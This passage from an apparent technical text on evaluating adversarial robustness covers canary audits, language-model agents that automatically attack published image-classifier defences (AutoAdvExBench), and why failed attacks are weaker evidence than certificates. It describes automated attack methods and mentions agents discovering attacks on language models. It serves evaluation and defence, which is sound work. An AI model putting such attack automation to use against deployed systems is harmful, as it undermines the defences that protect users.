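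2. Select the images that seem easiest to push into that class. The selection score is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is the true class's lead over the wrong one and ∇m is its gradient. This is the worst-case formula for a linear score, applied to the slope of the network at that image.
3. Replace the labels of these images with the wrong class, and train the defended model on the altered data.
4. For each canary whose false label the model has learned, search for the smallest perturbation that restores the original answer.

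Jung and Szyller compared three versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10: the standard method, TRADES, and MART, which puts more weight on misclassified inputs. Canaries made up 1% of the training set, the ℓ∞ limit was 8/255, and the figures are percentages:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
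| Standard adversarial training | 51.3 | 36.8 | 67.4 | 91.1 |
| MART | 52.7 | 35.5 | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 38.7 | 98.0 | 64.3 |

The three methods look almost equally robust in the first two columns but differ widely in the last. With standard adversarial training, a perturbation of half the limit reversed 61% of the learned canaries.

Ordinary images may be much less fragile than canaries. The model learned a label for each canary that contradicts the labels of similar images, and the audit selected images that were already easy to push across the boundary. The audit reveals differences between defences that do not show up in averages, but the 91.1% is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

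The method also requires control over training, so it cannot test a finished model. Jung and Szyller also did not test any model whose robustness was supposed to come from an optimiser's bias. Canaries could seriously distort such a test. In a linear model trained to the largest margin, a single mislabelled point near the boundary can shrink the margin or make the data non-separable, as in the poisoning examples. Even with adversarial training, adding 1% canaries lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 81.2% under the standard method.

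### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that people must tailor every adaptive attack by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this work language models could do. They filtered more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on attacking such systems.

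A language-model agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must return attacked images. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original value. The agents worked in four steps: run the defence on an image, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend this to a multi-step attack.

In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the real ones. The real code was often old, messy or poorly documented. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

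These figures soon rose. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course defences. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so an evaluator should treat 37% as a minimum for what automated attackers can now do. In another area, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that discovered attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

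The attempts were also cheap. In the March tests, running the language model cost between $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. At the higher price, 100 attempts on one defence would cost $374, far less than a specialist's time. Readers can therefore expect a developer who claims empirical robustness to have tried many automated adaptive attacks, with different models and instructions, before publishing. Attackers can do the same, so an unusual or complicated defence offers less protection than it did when each attack took an expert days of work.

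Automation makes independent checking more important because agents write faulty code too. One replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels. A separate program can easily check a claimed success by measuring the size of each perturbation and running the original model on the perturbed inputs.

An agent's failure is much harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed against 40 of the 51 real defences, and its results at each step show where it got stuck:

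| Where the attempt ended | Defences |
|---|---|
| The agent could not run the defence in the required form | 20 |
| It could run the defence but not make it differentiable | 9 |
| A single gradient step did not work | 9 |
| The attack with many steps did not work | 2 |

In 29 of these 40 failures, the agent never started an attack, so those 29 provide no evidence of robustness. Automated attackers can fail because the defence is strong or because a software library is missing, so a report should include how far each attempt got and whether the same agent could break a weaker version of the model.

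### Why a failed attack is weaker than a certificate

How strongly a failed attack supports robustness depends on the attack's detection rate, the share of existing adversarial perturbations it finds. Suppose that half of all test inputs have an adversarial perturbation within the limit, and the attack finds 60% of those. Measured robust accuracy is then 70% instead of 50%, and 29% of the inputs that survive the attack are in fact vulnerable. An attack that finds 99% would reduce this share to about 1%. On most networks nobody knows the detection rate, and a test with a retrained final layer gives only a rough idea of it.

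More attacks help only if they fail for different reasons. Ten attacks that all follow the same masked gradient provide little more evidence than one. The procedure therefore combines gradient attacks with transfer and gradient-free attacks.

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those that no existing attack would find, so a single counterexample within the radius refutes it. Jung and Szyller point out that one adversarial example cannot refute an empirical claim such as "50% robust accuracy", because the claim already allows for failures. They also ran their canary audit on two certified defences. The average certified radius was much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. With randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, it was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. But the attacks never restored the original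 label within a certified radius, even on inputs chosen to be fragile.

Certificates from randomised smoothing hold only with high probability, and all certificates depend on correct arithmetic. Training for certificates can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the same experiments without canaries, CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have provable output bounds, reached only 35.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.2% for standard adversarial training.

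Attacks and certificates are most useful together, because attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly without an attack. Attacks succeed on 350 of these, and certificates at the claimed ε cover 300 others. The remaining 250 are undecided, so robust accuracy is between 30% and 55%. A claim of 60% would therefore be false, and a claim of 50% would still need proof.
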